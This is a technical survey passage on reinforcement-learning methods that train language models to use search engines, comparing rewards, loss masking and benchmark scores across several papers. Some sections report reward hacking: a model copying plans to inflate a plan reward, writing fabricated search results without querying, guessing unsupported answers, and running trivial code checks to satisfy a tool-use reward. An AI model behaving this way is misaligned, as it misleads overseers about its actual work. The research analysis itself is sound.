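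The limit is four actions, although the prompt tells the model that it can search as many times as it wants. (One published rollout has four searches followed by an answer, so the answer itself evidently does not count.)

The exact-match reward is 1 if the answer equals a stored reference answer after normalisation, which removes differences such as capitalisation and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. There is no format reward, because the trained models already used the tags correctly. The loop also enforces the format indirectly, since a model that misuses the tags gets no search results or leaves no answer to score.

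### One question from start to finish

In one of the published rollouts, a model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base model has to find where the company that distributed "Revenge", a single by the rapper XXXTentacion, is based. This takes two steps, or hops, because the model has to identify the company before it can look up the location.

The model first wrote that it needed to find the company, and searched for the name of the single plus the words "distributed company". The program paused generation and inserted the retrieved passages. One described a mixtape, also called *Revenge*, that Empire Distribution had released in May 2017. The model concluded that Empire Distribution was the company and searched for "Empire Distribution location". A new passage listed the company's headquarters as San Francisco, California, with other offices in New York City and Atlanta. The model answered "San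 Francisco, California", which matched the stored answer and earned a reward of 1.

A RAG system would have searched only for the original question, which doesn't mention Empire Distribution, so it might never have found the passage about the company's headquarters. But the first passage named the mixtape's distributor, and the model assumed that the same company had distributed the single. It would have earned the same reward for guessing the city correctly.

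### Loss masking

Most of the text in such a rollout comes from Wikipedia. Suppose the model writes 60 tokens and the program inserts 400. If the trainer averages the update over all 460 tokens, 87% of the update concerns text that the model did not write. The update makes the model more likely to write those passages itself after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one, even though they may be accurate. Neither change teaches the model to search. The formulas for PPO and GRPO also assume that the model sampled every token in the rollout, which is false for the inserted ones.

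Loss masking leaves the inserted tokens out of the calculation. Each token t has an indicator Iₜ, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the program inserted it. If Lₜ is what the token would contribute to the objective, the trainer maximises

(sum of Iₜ × Lₜ) / (sum of Iₜ)

In the example, the divisor is 60, and only the model's reasoning, queries and answer affect the update. The passages stay in the context, so they still influence what the model writes next.

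Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with and without the mask. Exact match averaged 0.431 over seven test sets with masking and 0.343 without, and masking helped on every set. The 3-billion-parameter base model improved less, from 0.262 to 0.303, and did slightly worse with masking on two sets of multi-hop questions. Even without masking, the larger model beat ordinary RAG, which averaged 0.304. A model can therefore learn to search without the mask, but masking adds almost no overhead and improves results considerably.

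### How well Search-R1 worked

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and an appendix adds 14-billion-parameter models. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), which contains questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, which contains multi-hop questions, meaning ones that require several facts. All passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Besides NQ and HotpotQA, the test sets were TriviaQA and PopQA, which mostly ask for single facts, and the multi-hop datasets 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Training lasted 500 steps and used PPO by default.

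The scores below are average exact match over the seven test sets.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, instruction-tuned model | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| RAG, instruction-tuned model | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1, base model | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1, instruction-tuned model | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

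*Search-R1* reports relative improvements over RAG of 41% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The 41% is for a base model, while the 20% is for an instruction-tuned model, which scored 0.325 against 0.270 for RAG. The 3-billion-parameter base model gained only about 12%. It scored 0.088 on Bamboogle, well below the 0.224 that the same model scored after reinforcement learning without search. It had apparently learned to look up single facts but had barely learned to combine them.

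Comparing Search-R1 with RAG can also overstate what search adds, because the RAG models received no training on these questions. Search-R1 trained on two of the datasets and could learn how their answers are usually phrased. The models trained without a search engine had the same advantage, so comparing Search-R1 with them gives a better estimate of the benefit of searching. The trained 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.276 without search and 0.431 with it.

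The instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and learned faster, but the base models caught up during training. On the test sets, the 7-billion-parameter base model finished ahead of its instruction-tuned counterpart. That ranking depends on the algorithm, however, as the comparison with GRPO shows:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 |
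| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 |

GRPO learned faster at first because PPO has to train its reward-predicting network before its advantages become useful. After many steps, GRPO's reward collapsed, while PPO's stayed stable. When a run diverged, the team went back to the last stable checkpoint, so a GRPO score may come from a shorter run. GRPO was about one point ahead in three of the four comparisons and eight points behind in the other. With the default groups of 5 rollouts, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.350. It averaged 0.363 with groups of 3 and 0.410 with single rollouts, which turn GRPO into the older algorithm REINFORCE. Larger groups sped up learning but increased the risk of collapse.

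The 7-billion-parameter base model also searched more as training went on. For the first 100 steps, its responses became much shorter and the reward rose only slightly, because the model was mainly dropping filler words and learning the format. Then the reward, the number of searches and the response length all rose. The length included the retrieved passages, so it is a poor measure of how much the model was reasoning.

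Retrieving more text did not always help. The same model averaged 0.375 with one passage per search, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. Early progress was fastest with five passages, but the reward later declined. Jin, Zeng and colleagues suggest that one passage too often misses the needed fact, and that five include enough irrelevant text to make the model less likely to use its search results.

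### Wikipedia, imitation search and the live web

Other groups tried different rewards and sources of search results in the same months. They also masked retrieved text, and several replaced the exact-match reward with an F1 reward, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) stayed close to the Search-R1 design in *ReSearch*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, using GRPO and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward was the F1 score, or 0.1 if that score was 0 but the format was correct. All 19,938 training questions came from MuSiQue, yet the models also beat the untrained methods on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. The number of searches and the length of the responses both grew steadily. The team excluded retrieved text when measuring length, so this growth is better evidence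 than the Search-R1 curve that the model itself wrote more.

*ReSearch* also presents a rollout in which the model recognised that a search had returned the wrong person and wrote a more specific query. The paper describes this as reflection that emerged during reinforcement learning. But the rollout came from the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which may have learned to correct itself before this training began.

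*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to search a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. A model that never searches cannot learn that searching helps, which is a version of the zero-reward problem. In the first stage, on 350 questions, the model therefore earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not its answer was right. The second stage, on 8,148 questions, instead rewarded the answer's F1 score and subtracted 2 for bad formatting. Without the first stage, the Llama model stopped searching and answered every question directly.

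The choice of questions mattered as much as the reward. Song and colleagues scored their models by containment, which accepts any response that includes the reference answer. The Qwen base model averaged 60.6% over three test sets after training on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 54.6% after training on HotpotQA alone and 43.6% after training on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone. The 2WikiMultiHopQA run earned higher training rewards than the HotpotQA run despite its lower test score, which shows that a reward curve can be misleading when the questions are too similar.

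A local copy of Wikipedia is cheap to search but much smaller and tidier than the web. Training on a commercial search engine may take hundreds of thousands of paid requests and gives no control over the quality of the results. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replaced the search engine with a second language model that writes plausible results. They collected real searches, labelled each document as useful or noisy, and fine-tuned the second model to write either kind on request. They then used it to train models to search, starting from both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

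Control over the results let the team make training gradually harder. At step i of m, the probability of a noisy document was

pᵢ = p_start + ((4^(i/m) − 1) / 3) × (p_end − p_start)

Because 4^(1/2) is 2, the probability had made only a third of its rise halfway through training. Most of the difficulty came late, after the model had learned how to search. The Qwen2.5-3B base model reached an average exact match of 34.5% with this schedule, compared with 32.6% when the probability stayed at 0.5 throughout.

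At test time every model used Google. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 40.9% after training on imitation search results and 39.5% after training on Google, a difference that may not be meaningful. The quality of the imitation mattered more. The Qwen2.5-3B base model scored 30.5% after training with a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter imitator, 34.5% with a 14-billion-parameter one, and 32.8% with Google. The imitator's prompt contained the original question and its correct answer, which helps it write useful documents about facts it doesn't know. But this also meant it could return the right answer to a badly chosen query, which a real search engine would be less likely to do. The good results on Google suggest that this did not harm the models' queries, although these scores don't measure query quality directly.

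*ZeroSearch* also directly compares base models from different families, which most zero-RL experiments do not. The Llama-3.2-3B base model reached 36.1%, slightly more than Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen had far outperformed the same Llama model in the Countdown experiments, so its advantage there does not extend to every task.

| System | Starting models | Search results during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
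| *Search-R1* | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B, base and instruct | 2018 Wikipedia | Exact match |
| *ReSearch* | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, base and instruct | 2018 Wikipedia | F1, or 0.1 for format alone |
| *R1-Searcher* | Qwen2.5-7B base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2019 Wikipedia | Searching and format, then F1 |
| *ZeroSearch* | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Llama-3.2-3B, base and instruct | Text written by another model | F1 |

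Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method. Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter base model scored 43.1% in its own paper, where it searched Wikipedia, and 39.5% when Sun and colleagues retrained it with Google and an F1 reward.

*DeepResearcher* (2025) describes training a model on the live web, which required handling request limits, inconsistent page formats, sites that block automated visitors, and slow responses. It reports that the model learned to plan, compare answers from several sources, and admit when it could not find an exact answer. *LiteResearcher* (2026) identifies the noise and instability of the real web as the main bottleneck for this kind of training. It instead uses a virtual web that mirrors the structure of the real one but runs in isolation, with training questions that become harder over time.

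### Format rewards, starting models and search quality

These experiments differ in too many ways to show which choices matter. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, May 2025) changed one part of the Search-R1 system at a time.

They began with the format reward that *Search-R1* had left out, giving it a weight of 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the others. With a weight of 0.2, a right answer earned 1 in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong format, while a wrong answer earned 0.2 and 0. The table gives average exact match for the base models.

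| Base model and algorithm | Answer reward only | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 |

One of these six scores fell, as did three of the six for instruction-tuned models, although the team describes the improvement as consistent. The change mainly helped the weaker base models. On Bamboogle, the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO improved from 0.088 to 0.323, which suggests that its trouble with multi-hop questions had come largely from the format. Its average of 0.389 is 44% above RAG, compared with 12% in the original paper, and higher than either score for the instruction-tuned version trained with PPO. Setting the weight too high lowered the final scores.

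Jin, Yoon and colleagues also tried starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. It scored only 0.344 with PPO, against 0.434 for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. With GRPO, its training collapsed and it scored 0.100. The reasoning model rarely searched early in training, which the team attributes to weak instruction-following, so it had few successful searches to learn from.

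The quality of the search engine affects both accuracy and habits. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with four engines, all using the same copy of Wikipedia:

| Search engine | Average exact match | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.241 | Stop searching |
| BM25, which matches words | 0.352 | Search more and more often |
| E5, which matches meaning, with approximate lookup | 0.379 | Search a moderate number of times |
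| E5 with exact lookup | 0.430 | Search a moderate number of times |

All these habits are sensible responses to the engine's quality. Searching is pointless when the results are random, and a model that gets weak results needs to search again. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of the model's skill unless we also know how good the engine was.

A model trained with one engine could generally use another. After training with the exact version of E5, the model scored 0.424 on Bamboogle with the same engine and 0.560 with Google. On a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, switching to Google raised its score from 0.265 to 0.603. On GPQA Diamond the score hardly changed, from 0.288 to 0.293, probably because its science questions depend more on reasoning than on looking up facts. The results support training with a cheap local engine and switching to a better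 one later.

### What exact match misses

Exact match can reject a correct answer because it uses a different name from the stored answer. One question in *Search-R1* asks for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, and the stored answer is "The Blue Album". The model found a passage explaining that the album was self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", answered "Weezer", and received no reward. *Search-R1* lists this as a failure of the model, but "Weezer" is arguably the album's real title.

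*ReSearch* scored the same answers by exact match and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For the model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base, accuracy on HotpotQA was 40.6% by exact match and 60.3% according to the judge. The judge may be too lenient, but exact match probably still rejects many correct answers.

The reported gains are unlikely to come mostly from the model learning to phrase answers as the dataset does. Averaged over four test sets, the model trained from the 7-billion-parameter base beat the best untrained method by 13.6 points on exact match and by 15.0 points according to the judge. If the model had learned only the dataset's phrasing, its lead should have shrunk when the judge accepted other phrasings.

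Containment and F1 are more lenient than exact match, but each has its own faults. F1 is twice the number of words that the answer and the reference share, divided by the total number of words in both. For the reference answer "San Francisco, California", the scores are:

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
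| It is based in San Francisco, California | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| San Diego, California | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

F1 gives the wrong city more credit than a full sentence containing the right one. Containment can instead reward a long response that mentions many possible answers. Song and colleagues found that it produced long responses full of extraneous information. Sun and colleagues report that exact match had the same effect in their early experiments. This is odd because a strict exact match would reject a long answer even if it included the right one.

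Song and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with each reward. Average accuracy, measured by containment, was 39.7% after training with exact match, 59.5% with containment and 60.6% with F1. Almost all the difference came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the model trained with exact match scored 62.0%, close to the 65.4% from F1. The rewards also used different scales, since a wrong answer lost 1 point under exact match and containment but earned 0 under F1. Exact match worked well in *Search-R1*, so this experiment does not show that it generally fails as a reward.

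Stored answers can also go out of date. One of the Wikipedia passages that Search-R1 retrieved describes the wrestler Chris Jericho as the current holder of a Japanese championship. If a dataset stored his name as the answer to who holds that title, a model that found the present champion on the live web would receive a reward of 0. Training with an old copy of Wikipedia hides this problem because neither the passages nor the stored answers change. It also doesn't reward the model for preferring recent information.

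Exact match can also reward an answer that has no evidence behind it. The model trained with random passages still answered 24.1% of the test questions correctly, presumably from memory or by guessing, and exact match rewards a remembered answer as much as a researched one. In another *Search-R1* rollout, the question was whether the baseball executive Jed Hoyer is older than the businessman John William Henry II. The model found Henry's date of birth, searched for Hoyer's, and wrote that it had found the date 7 December 1973. It correctly answered that Henry is older. The paper prints only part of what the model retrieved, and Hoyer's date of birth is not in that part, though it may have been in the rest. The model would have received the same reward if it had invented the date, and a random guess between the two men would have been correct half the time.

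Guessing carries no risk under this reward, because a wrong answer and an admission of failure both earn 0, while a correct guess earns the full reward. In a third rollout, the model searched three times for an award connected with an article about Google, found nothing relevant and answered "National Magazine Award". The stored answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

Song and colleagues observed a more blatant failure, in which the model wrote its own "search results" without issuing a query. They added a format rule against this. Such a rule can show that the passages came from the search engine, but not that the model used them.

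Jin, Yoon and colleagues tried rewarding successful retrieval. A model that gave a wrong answer in the right format earned an extra 0.1 if the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. This lowered the average score of the 3-billion-parameter base model from 0.389 to 0.340 with PPO and barely changed it with GRPO (0.382 to 0.385). For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average fell by about one point with either algorithm. The team suggests that the answer reward already encourages good queries, because finding the relevant passage usually leads to a right answer. Their experiment did not test whether a reward can discourage unsupported answers, since a right answer in the right format earned 1 even if no passage supported it.

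## When search training fails without supervised examples

The base models in *Search-R1* learned to search without supervised examples, but their task was fairly simple. They had three pairs of tags to use, and most questions needed only a few searches. Training fails more often when the model must follow a fixed structure, such as writing a plan first, or search for dozens of steps. The usual remedy is a supervised warm-up, often on rollouts from a stronger model. This gives up part of what makes zero-RL attractive, so it matters when a model needs a warm-up and what the examples contribute.

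### Planning before searching

A model that bases each query on the last set of results can lose track of the question. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where the 2007 winner of the Ballon d'Or, a football award, was playing in 2012. A model without a plan put both parts into one query, retrieved pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards, and answered "Lionel Messi". A model with a plan first found that Kaká had won in 2007, then looked up his club in 2012 and answered "Real Madrid".

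Qian and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, wanted models to plan this way every time. The model must list its sub-questions before it searches. For each one, it reasons, searches, and writes a short summary of the evidence. The summary step, called refining, comes from an earlier method, AutoRefine. Training uses the same questions, 2018 copy of Wikipedia and loss masking as *Search-R1*, and runs GRPO with groups of 5 rollouts.

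The reward is the F1 score of the answer. Only if that score is 0 does the model earn something for structure:

R = 0.1 × format reward + 0.1 × plan reward

The format reward is 1 if all the tags are correct and a reasoning block comes directly before every search, 0.5 if only the tags are correct, and 0 otherwise. The plan reward is based on the word overlap between each sub-question and the reasoning for that step, again measured as an F1 score and averaged over the steps. If the average is above 0.25, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the reward is the average itself.

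In one published rollout, the second sub-question is "Determine the name of the ship used by this team leader." The model's reasoning for that step is "Next, I need to determine the name of the ship used by Fridtjof Nansen." The sentences have 11 and 14 words and share 8, so their F1 score is 16/25, or 0.64, well above the threshold.

Without the threshold, the model could raise its plan reward from 0.64 to 1 by repeating the sub-question word for word. Around step 90 of a run from the Qwen2.5-3B base model, it began copying the plan into its reasoning blocks, and the average training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Qian and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it is an unusual case because copying raised one small part of the reward while the total collapsed. With the threshold at 0.25, the model gained nothing by copying more than it needed, and training stayed stable. Thresholds of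 0.5 and 0.75 lowered the final average exact match by 1.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

The plan reward also penalises long reasoning. A 100-word block can't score above 0.2 against an 11-word sub-question, even if it contains all 11 words. This may do little harm on Wikipedia questions, where a sentence or two of reasoning is often enough, but it would work badly on harder problems.

### Three ways the training failed

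Qian and colleagues first tried to teach planning by reinforcement learning alone. They gave three models 200 steps of training in refining and then trained them on planning. In a fourth run, they trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model on planning without teaching it to refine first. Only one of the four runs worked:

| Starting model | Refining first? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | Yes | Score rose steadily to 0.69 |
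| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | No sustained improvement |
| Qwen3-4B base | Yes | Stable for about 50 steps, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | No | Score reached 0.55, then fell to 0.10 |

They explain the failures using entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06 (with natural logarithms). An 80–20 split gives 0.5, and 12 equally likely tokens give about 2.5.

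The instruction-tuned model's outputs varied too little. Its entropy started near 0.06 and stayed there, while the base model of the same size started at about 0.5. Qian and colleagues blame instruction tuning for the narrow outputs. GRPO can learn almost nothing from five nearly identical attempts. The model also wrote plans in the right format but did not use them. In one rollout it skipped the reasoning, issued the same query twice, and named a singer who did not appear in the retrieved passages.

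Qwen3-4B base had the opposite problem. After about 50 steps, its entropy rose above 2.5, its output format broke down, and the rewards disappeared. In one example, the model had to name the American actress and comedian who had studied alongside Doreen Cannon. A retrieved passage listed Anne Meara, the right answer, but the model chose Dyan Cannon from another passage and then wrote fragments of words and symbols.

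The last run failed because the model had no training in refining, a skill that planning depends on. A plan is useful only if the model can extract the answer to one sub-question from the search results and use it in the next. The Qwen2.5-3B base model wrote sensible plans and queries but could not use the search results. Its entropy was unstable, reaching 1.0 at step 10 and 0.9 at step 120. In one rollout, it produced malformed tags, made stray remarks about ChatGPT, and gave "and" as its answer.

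The comparison between the two base-model runs is the most informative, because the model and the planning reward were the same and only the earlier training differed. The other two diagnoses are weaker because each rests on a single model, and "training stability" only describes what went wrong with Qwen3-4B. Low entropy is not always a problem, since the successful run finished at about 0.1. All these failures come from Qwen models. The Llama-3.2-3B base model did badly with AutoRefine, but AutoRefine has no planning stage, so that failure is not evidence about planning.

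Training can also fail gradually. Qian and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on refining and planning together, and its exact match rose to about 0.405 by step 100 before falling to 0.35. Most of its rollouts were malformed and earned nothing, while a minority had a partly correct format and earned rewards. The best checkpoint averaged 0.405 over the seven test sets used in *Search-R1*. AutoRefine, which leaves out planning, reached 0.455 with the same model, so trying to learn planning directly gave worse results.

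### A small model as the teacher

The model from the one successful run, Qwen2.5-3B base, generated the examples for all the other models. It had learned to plan after 200 steps on refining and 200 on planning, without any supervised examples, so it is a zero-RL model in the strict sense. Qian and colleagues used it to answer the training questions and kept only rollouts with the required structure and a correct answer. They ranked these by the number of searches, the variety of the queries and the amount of refining, then chose 4,500. Half of those had two search steps, a fifth had one, a fifth had three, and the rest had more.

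Each target model then went through three passes of supervised fine-tuning on these rollouts, followed by 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The targets ranged from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and included base and instruction-tuned models, so most were larger than their teacher. After the supervised warm-up, entropy was between 0.12 and 0.28 in all eight measured runs, and reinforcement learning no longer collapsed.

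The Qwen2.5-3B base model scored 0.379 after the warm-up alone and 0.430 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.405 for AutoRefine. Across 12 models, the average gain over AutoRefine on multi-hop questions was 5.3 points. Much of that came from the Llama-3.2-3B base model, which rose from 0.151 to 0.337. Qian and colleagues caution against giving this jump much weight, because the model had failed to follow AutoRefine's format. Excluding that model, the average gain is 4.1 points. The 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 base models gained only 1.2 and 1.5 points.

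These comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from planning. Unlike the AutoRefine models, the planning models had a warm-up, so some of the improvement may come from exposure to good rollouts of any kind. A separate test isolates the plan reward, which added 1.7 points on multi-hop questions for the 3-billion-parameter base model and 2.5 for its instruction-tuned version.

The team also tested a stronger teacher by replacing the 4,500 rollouts with the same number of correct ones from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model 24 times the size of the original teacher. The table gives average exact match.

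| Target model | All questions, 72B teacher | All questions, 3B teacher | Multi-hop, 72B teacher | Multi-hop, 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.414 | 0.430 | 0.362 | 0.370 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.451 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 0.438 | 0.453 | 0.390 | 0.396 |

The small teacher was better by 1.4 points on average, but most of this lead came from single-hop questions, which hardly need a plan. On multi-hop questions the average difference was half a point, and on Bamboogle the large teacher was better for all three models. Training after the 72B warm-up collapsed in several runs with the 7-billion-parameter and Qwen3 models, so their scores come from the best checkpoints before the collapse.

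The difference in stability is therefore more interesting than the difference in accuracy. Qian and colleagues suggest that the 72B model reasons in ways that a small model can't reliably reproduce. A small model fine-tuned on those rollouts would then imitate a style that it can't sustain when it generates its own attempts. This is plausible, but they did not test it with a large teacher that wrote in a simpler style.

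### A model that stopped searching

Even a model trained on many examples of searches can lose the ability to search during reinforcement learning. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with Youtu-LLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Tencent. After general pretraining, the model had gone through mid-training, a stage in which it keeps learning to predict text but on a particular kind of material, in this case 200 billion tokens of rollouts by AI agents, including 60 billion tokens of web research.

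They mainly wanted to teach the model to predict the next steps and estimate its chance of success before each action. They compared ordinary mid-training with a version that added such predictions to the research and mathematics rollouts. They then tried several combinations of supervised fine-tuning, on about 4,000 search rollouts, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference or if DeepSeek-V3.1 judged it equivalent, with a penalty of 0.01 for invalid actions.

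| Training after mid-training | Ordinary mid-training | Mid-training with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| The same, with predictions in the fine-tuning examples | 47.0 | 49.1 |

The scores are average accuracy on the same seven test sets, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.1, so they are not comparable with exact-match scores. Reinforcement learning alone was about half as accurate as reinforcement learning after a warm-up, and less accurate than the warm-up alone. The gap between reinforcement learning with and without a warm-up was widest on questions that take several searches. On MuSiQue, for example, the model with ordinary mid-training scored 8.0 without a warm-up and 30.2 with one.

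Late in training, the model had stopped searching and was answering every question immediately from memory. This behavior is hard to train away because a model that often misuses the search tool may earn more reward by guessing. It then makes fewer and fewer searches that could earn a reward, until there are none left to reinforce.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues go too far in concluding that reinforcement learning alone cannot reliably teach complex sequences of actions. In *Search-R1*, base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters learned to search with the same copy of Wikipedia and the same retriever that they used. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar problem in the *R1-Searcher* experiments, where a temporary reward for searching was enough to prevent it. Such a reward needs no examples, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues do not report trying one, so their result shows only that their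 model needed some kind of help.

### Longer searches on the web

Deep-research agents browse the web to answer hard questions. They may need dozens of searches per question, so a random attempt is much less likely to succeed than on NQ or HotpotQA. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent from Qwen3-14B, which was already instruction-tuned, so even their run without a warm-up is not zero-RL.

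To make the questions difficult, the team used a program that built trees of linked facts from Wikipedia and then blurred them, so that "Albert Einstein" became "a famous physicist" and "1992" became "early 1990s". The agent could search, or open a page to read more of it. OpenAI's o3 wrote the example rollouts, averaging 20.3 tool calls per question. Because OpenAI does not reveal o3's reasoning, the team had o3 write a short explanation for the steps afterwards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 14,000 of these rollouts, then trained it using GRPO, with groups of 8 and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

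To see what the warm-up contributed, they also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-14B. They tested on BrowseComp, whose questions have answers that are hard to find on the web; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; and Xbench-DeepSearch, another Chinese test. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tool calls in brackets where the team reported it for this comparison.

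| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Warm-up only | 4.7% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.0% (9.7) | 15.8% (8.2) | 33.3% (6.8) |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 10.0% (33.5) | 18.7% (20.4) | 35.3% (16.5) |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that the model without a warm-up "hardly learns" to earn more reward. It called the tools more often as training went on but repeated the same queries, while the warmed-up model learned to vary them. But on the tests, the warm-up made a large difference only on BrowseComp. On Xbench-DeepSearch, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by 13 points over the untrained model and came within 2 points of the full recipe. The finished InfoAgent scored 15.3%, 29.2% and 40.4%, higher than the scores in the last row, so the top two rows may come from different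 settings and small differences between rows mean little.

The choice of training questions also favoured the warmed-up model. The team tested it on each question four times and kept the 5,700 questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. At those rates, at least 90% of groups of 8 contain both successes and failures, as GRPO needs. The same questions may have been far too hard for the original Qwen3-14B. If it solved each one 3% of the time, only about 22% of its groups would contain a success.

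The length of the examples mattered too. Models fine-tuned only on rollouts with fewer than 10 tool calls scored 2.8% on BrowseComp, compared with 7.1% for those fine-tuned on longer rollouts. But on 80% of the questions, the models fine-tuned on longer rollouts reached their context limit, the most text they can take in at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend mixing in a few short rollouts to limit this.

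They also replaced their web search tool with the Wikipedia retriever from *Search-R1*. A model trained with that retriever scored 6.7% on BrowseComp when it later used the web search tool, compared with 10.0% for a model trained with the web search tool throughout. Jin, Yoon and colleagues had found that a model could train with a cheap local search engine and switch later with good results. For long searches, training this way seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, perhaps because the model never learns that searching further helps.

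On BrowseComp, InfoAgent outperformed the much larger WebSailor-72B, which scored 12.0%. InfoAgent's preparation also required far more resources than the warm-up in *Plan Before Search*, since it relied on thousands of long rollouts from one of the strongest models of 2025. It is unknown whether a small model could teach itself such long searches and then pass them on. The teacher in *Plan Before Search* never made more than five searches per question.

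### New skills or more frequent successes?

A supervised warm-up might help because it teaches skills that the base model lacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that current base models generally lack the planning, retrieval and backtracking that deep research requires. Alternatively, the base model might already be able to do these things, but so rarely that reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. If so, easier questions, partial rewards or a few rollouts from a small model should work as well as expensive examples from a large one.

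Several results fit the second explanation. Training on rollouts from a 3-billion-parameter model improved models with up to 14 billion parameters, which probably had little to learn from it about answering questions. The warm-up also needed very few examples. When Qian and colleagues cut it from 4,500 rollouts to 1,500, the final average fell only from 0.430 to 0.423. Youtu-LLM-2B collapsed without a warm-up even though it had seen 60 billion tokens of web research, so a lack of search examples is unlikely to be the cause. In its mid-training examples, searches were written as function calls, while the later prompt required tags, so the 4,000 warm-up rollouts may mainly have taught it a new format.

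A warm-up also failed to supply a missing skill in the attempt to teach models to look ahead. After fine-tuning on examples with predictions and then reinforcement learning, Youtu-LLM-2B used the required format 99.97% of the time, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points higher than without the predictions. Many predictions had little content. For a question about an old comic song, for example, the model predicted that it would run a search and that the results would contain the answer, and gave this plan a confidence of 100%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 0.1 points from the predictions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3. The predictions helped more when the model had also seen them in mid-training, where they raised accuracy from 45.2 to 49.1. The small warm-up taught the format, but learning to make useful predictions seems to have required far more data.

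The experiment on the order of training is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B base could learn to plan only after it had learned to refine. It may have lacked a skill that refining taught it, or it may have needed the more frequent rewards that came from answering more questions correctly after learning to refine. The model learned to refine through reinforcement learning, so even if it lacked a skill, that skill did not have to come from supervised examples.

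A model can succeed often and still not learn to rely on tools. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Its "Zero" run had no warm-up on tool use, but it started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which had already been trained to reason at length, so it is a useful comparison but not zero-RL. This model already solved 72.7% of the AIME 2025 problems without tools, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. During reinforcement learning, however, it drifted towards using code as little as possible. A reward that counted only right answers obtained with tool use raised the number of calls at first, but the model then went back to reasoning in text and running a trivial check at the end.

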